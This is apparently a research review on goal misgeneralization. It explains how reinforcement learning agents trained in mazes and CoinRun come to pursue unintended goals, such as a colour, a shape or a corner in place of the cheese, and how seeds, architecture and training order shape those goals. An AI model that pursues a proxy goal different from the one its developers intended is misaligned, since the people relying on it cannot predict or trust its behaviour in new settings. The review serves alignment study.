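Both kinds of network learned to use texture when it was reliable. The attention-based network relied on it slightly more than the convolutional one on shapes, but much less on digits. On digits, the difference between architectures was almost as large as the difference between textures that matched 25% and 100% of the time.

Later training could also reverse an early preference for object over texture. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on photographs in which texture was at first a mostly unreliable cue. In the conflict test, the networks chose by object 31% of the time and by texture 7%. After one more pass through training images in which texture was highly predictive, they chose by texture 83% of the time.

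### What is still missing for agents

A search of research preprints found no reinforcement learning study that changes only the architecture and measures which goal the agent pursues, though one may exist elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues each used one type of network, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varied the random seed but not the network. The agents in the Pong experiments followed the opponent's paddle to different degrees, but they differed in their input as well as their networks.

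The largest study of the goals that agents learn also used a single convolutional design. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then gave them pairs of other objects to choose between. The agents tended to pursue objects that matched the training goal's shape more than objects that matched its colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, but they list tests of other architectures as future work.

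Convolution alone may not explain the preference. The ResNet tested by Scimeca and colleagues was also convolutional and preferred colour, as did the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line. The experiments used different colours, shapes and training methods, any of which could have affected the preference.

The results for text and images are only indirect evidence about agents because an agent's training differs in ways that could change which goal it learns. A text or image network trains on a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent's behavior determines which situations it meets next, so an early tendency to run right in CoinRun affects the experience it later learns from. The timing of rewards can also favor one goal. In the question task, both rules gave the correct answer to every training example, but in Keys and Chests the agent had to collect keys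 before it could earn any reward, which may have made collecting keys a goal in itself.

It is also harder to measure which goal an agent has learned. A network that names a class or chooses the first word of a question nearly always shows some preference, even if the rest of its answer is nonsense, but an agent has to stay competent long enough to reach something. An agent may also pursue different goals in different places. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top right part of the maze. In some new mazes the network went to the top right corner and in others to the cheese, so testing it in only one maze could have misled researchers about what it had learned.

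To test this directly, researchers could train, for example, convolutional and attention-based agents on the same CoinRun levels, with many random seeds for each, until both types scored equally well. They could then move the coin and record where the agents went, distinguishing those that ran past it from those that got stuck. As in the experiment on questions, they would also need training levels that separate the two goals, to check that each network can learn either one.

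## Can an agent's goal in a new environment be predicted before it is tested?

Researchers can partly predict an agent's goal from its training. In one set of maze experiments, a simple model predicted most of an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects, based on which objects the agent had trained on. But fitting the model required test results from hundreds of agents trained in the same set-up. In another set, agents that differed only in their random seed were equally competent but preferred different objects.

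### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Every line in training had been yellow, so following colour and following shape had earned the same reward.

The agent in this test sees a shrunken image of the maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many trials, the agent may have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

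Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and shapes that stayed visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Agents sometimes stepped on one object on the way to the other, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so poor visibility can't fully explain the original result. But when the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek highlight two fully competent agents, one that preferred the green line and one that preferred the yellow gem. These two agents differed only in their random seed, which also determined the training mazes.

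### The colour channel behind the choice

An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, the objects appear in these two grids as follows.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
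| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

Suppose an agent has learned to look for a line in the green grid. It can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to care about colour. If the line is green, the same rule makes the agent appear to care about shape, because it sees both objects and can go to the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The colours in the original background textures were unevenly spread across the three grids, which may have made the green grid more useful than the red. With black backgrounds, the agents treated red and green lines much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, though many had no strong preference.

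If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They often did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red grid. The agents then had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in that grid. About half went for each object. All the agents had to use the red grid in training, so a different choice of grid can't explain the split, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek offer no other explanation.

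### How many runs does it take to see a rare goal?

Some preferences were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Its preference was not due to chance in testing, given the number of mazes.

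If a training procedure produces some behaviour with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 500 runs, this gives the following chances.

| Training runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

Many of the experiments on agents use three to ten runs per method, so they would almost certainly miss such a behaviour. Each run in the simplified maze takes 40 minutes, so 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 hours on one graphics processor. Each run in the original maze took 40 hours, so 1,500 runs would take nearly seven years.

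A single case also gives only a rough estimate of how rare the behaviour is. One occurrence in 512 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, at 95% confidence. But Agent-439 was one of about ten agents in this group that behaved unusually in some way. Another did worse than random when the lines were pure red, green or blue. The rate of unusual behaviour of any kind may therefore be closer to 1 in 50.

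An agent's score on familiar tasks may not help predict its goal in a new environment. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting competence in a speech recognition model trained with six different seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar kinds of recordings but by 8.57 points on an unfamiliar collection. The version with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the unfamiliar ones.

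### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to look for signs of the learned rule inside the network while it handles familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). In training, correct strings such as "(())" had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while incorrect strings broke both rules. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "())(()", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested, because its third bracket closes nothing.

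All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings, but they followed different rules on strings like the last one. One-layer transformers never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the seed and other training settings. Two-layer transformers followed the nesting rule more often than three-layer ones, so adding layers didn't always make that rule more likely.

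The attention weights helped predict which rule a transformer would follow on new strings. In some transformers, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Transformers that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But the attention pattern didn't necessarily cause this behaviour. When Li and colleagues made the attention uniform, transformers with the most common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely. Li and colleagues could use the pattern to predict the rule only because they had already tested many similar transformers on strings where the rules give different answers.

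Finding an internal representation of a goal in an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue that goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. They found 11 channels in a middle layer that tracked the cheese's position, and replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed that move in only 11%. The agent therefore used information about the cheese's position, but in some mazes it still didn't go to the cheese.

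The maze's layout partly predicted when this would happen. Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, and from the path and straight-line distances between the cheese and the point where the routes split. Their predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese. But they first had to observe the agent's choices in thousands of unfamiliar mazes.

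### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They trained 298 agents in mazes. Some trained to reach one object, such as a red cross, and others trained on a second object afterwards. Some also had distractors in their training mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some test objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

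They first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to predict. If each object has a score, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young estimated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of these pairs. Training had never rewarded the agents for this consistency.

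The agents generally preferred shape to colour, but this depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. A list φ records which features an object has, with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The object's value is

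v = φ · Sw,

where S is a matrix of saliences that determines how strongly training affects each feature. S can also link features, so that training on one changes the value of another.

The method then simulates training. It adjusts w step by step to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, until the goal's value reaches a target, 1/τ. A smaller τ means that the agent pursues its goal more reliably. If w₀ is the starting value and training has no distractors, the final result is

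w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is how far the goal's value is below the target. The rest of the formula distributes this shortfall among the goal's features according to their saliences. Training moves w to the nearest point where the goal has the target value, a step known as a projection.

Suppose all values start at zero, the target is 5, and the agent trains on a red cross. Colours have a salience of 1, shapes have a salience of 2, and S doesn't link different features. Salience counts twice, once when training changes w and again when S turns w into a value, so the cross shape gains four times as much value as red:

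value of red = 5 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1

value of cross = 5 × 2² / (1² + 2²) = 4.

A blue cross is then worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. If the agent reaches one of them, it chooses the blue cross with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. If colour rather than shape has the salience of 2, the red ring is worth 4 and the blue cross is worth 1, so the agent chooses the red ring with the same probability. In both cases, the agent trained on the same object and is equally good at reaching it.

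Architecture could influence an agent's goal through these saliences. For example, if attention made colour easier to learn than shape, an attention-based agent could have different preferences from a convolutional one, even if both were trained identically. But the saliences also depend on the environment. Black had the lowest salience of any feature in Brown and Young's mazes, where the walls were also black. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to estimate S again for a different network in the same mazes.

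The preferences in Brown and Young's data were weaker than those in the example. The fitted target was about 1.4 instead of 5, and training on a red cross affected the cross shape about twice as strongly as red, rather than four times.

They compared their method with simpler alternatives, using an error measure that is zero when the predicted choice frequencies exactly match the observed ones.

| Prediction method | Held-out training histories | Fitted on one training stage, tested on two |
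|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method worked almost as well on new training histories as on those used to fit it. It also predicted the effects of two training stages when fitted only to agents that had gone through one. On the full data, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference. When Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0%.

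The method can predict an untested agent's preferences, but only after researchers have tested many other agents. The full dataset used to fit it had about eight million test episodes. Researchers would probably have to collect new data for a new network or a new kind of environment.

### Earlier goals can survive later training

An agent's most recent goal doesn't necessarily replace its earlier ones. Brown and Young trained an agent with a blue diamond as its goal, then with a red cross. It learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. Across all the agents with two training stages, features that appeared only in the first goal remained much more attractive than they would have been without the first stage.

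The projection formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent in the example trains on a red cross and then on a red ring. It already values red at 1, so the ring starts only 4 below the target. Training on the ring adds 0.8 to red and 3.2 to the ring shape, without reducing the value of crosses.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
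| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

After training on the cross and then the ring, a red cross is worth 5.8 and a red ring is worth 5. The agent would choose the cross about 69% of the time, even though it trained on the ring more recently. If it trained on the ring first, it would prefer the ring instead. If the two goals had no features in common, each would end up worth 5 and the order wouldn't matter.

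Brown and Young saw the same pattern in their agents. A shared feature gained value in the second stage, while the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature. Its overall effect was small, since the prediction method that ignored order had almost the same error as the full method.

Earlier training can also have lasting effects on language models, depending on the later training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained 11 versions of a language model to give different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions. They then tried to make each version neutral. Training the models to imitate a roughly balanced set of answers worked for all 11. But training on a balanced set of pairs of preferred and rejected answers left them close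 to their original preferences, and neutralizing the strongest preferences required a clear majority of opposing answers.

Liu and colleagues also combined this preference training with reinforcement learning. The models kept the most of their original preferences when preference training came first. This experiment measured answers to survey questions, not goals an agent pursues, but it suggests that both the methods and their order affect whether an early preference survives.

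Two models that behave alike can also respond differently to the same further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports this for language models with matching results on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. They diverged because the last part of their pretraining had been different. Predicting a model's later behaviour may therefore require knowing its training history as well as its current test results.

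### The goal can change during a single run

An agent may also pursue different goals at different points in the same training run. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. A policy's regret, G, is how far its average return falls below the best possible one. Its complexity, λ, describes the geometry of regret around the network's current weights. Roughly, λ is lower if the weights can vary in more ways without making the policy worse.

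After n episodes, an idealized learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n.

Suppose going to a corner has a regret of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, while going to the cheese has a regret of 0.02 and a complexity of 20. The learner favours the corner as long as 0.08n is less than 15 log n, or up to about 1,350 episodes. After that, it favours the cheese, because the cheese's lower regret outweighs its greater complexity.

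Elliott and colleagues observed a similar sequence in a real agent. During training, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Each change came with a sharp fall in regret and a rise in estimated complexity. If training had ended before the last change, the agent would have kept going to the corner.

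Complexity depends on how a network's weights determine its policy, so architecture could affect which goal an agent learns first and how long it keeps that goal. But the mathematics is for an idealized learner, and it predicts only the general pattern for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why did some agents follow colour and others shape?

The yellow-line agents often appeared to choose by colour, and Brown and Young's agents by shape, although both sets of agents used convolutional networks and the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

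One possible explanation is how the image encodes colour. Agents could detect a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and those that relied on green couldn't see a red line on a black background. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each used a single grid, so their agents didn't have the same choice. Backgrounds also mattered in both experiments. Removing the textures changed the yellow-line agents' preferences, and black objects were hard to distinguish from the walls in Brown and Young's mazes.

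The specific shapes may matter as much as the general contrast between shape and colour. If Brown and Young had tested only red diamonds, they might have concluded that convolutional agents prefer colour. Similarly, if Ramanauskas and Şimşek had tested only their white-line agents on a yellow line and a white gem, they would have found just one highly competent agent with a strong preference for the matching colour.

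The networks and training also differed. Brown and Young's network had three convolutional layers, while the yellow-line agents' network was much deeper. The yellow-line agents trained for 10 million steps, and Brown and Young's agents trained for 3 million steps per stage. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which produced the different preferences.

Besides using only one architecture, Brown and Young trained each sequence of goals with a single seed. They argue that using many similar sequences partly makes up for this. Averaging over those sequences can show how salient crosses usually are, but not how often retraining the same agent with a new seed would reverse its preference.
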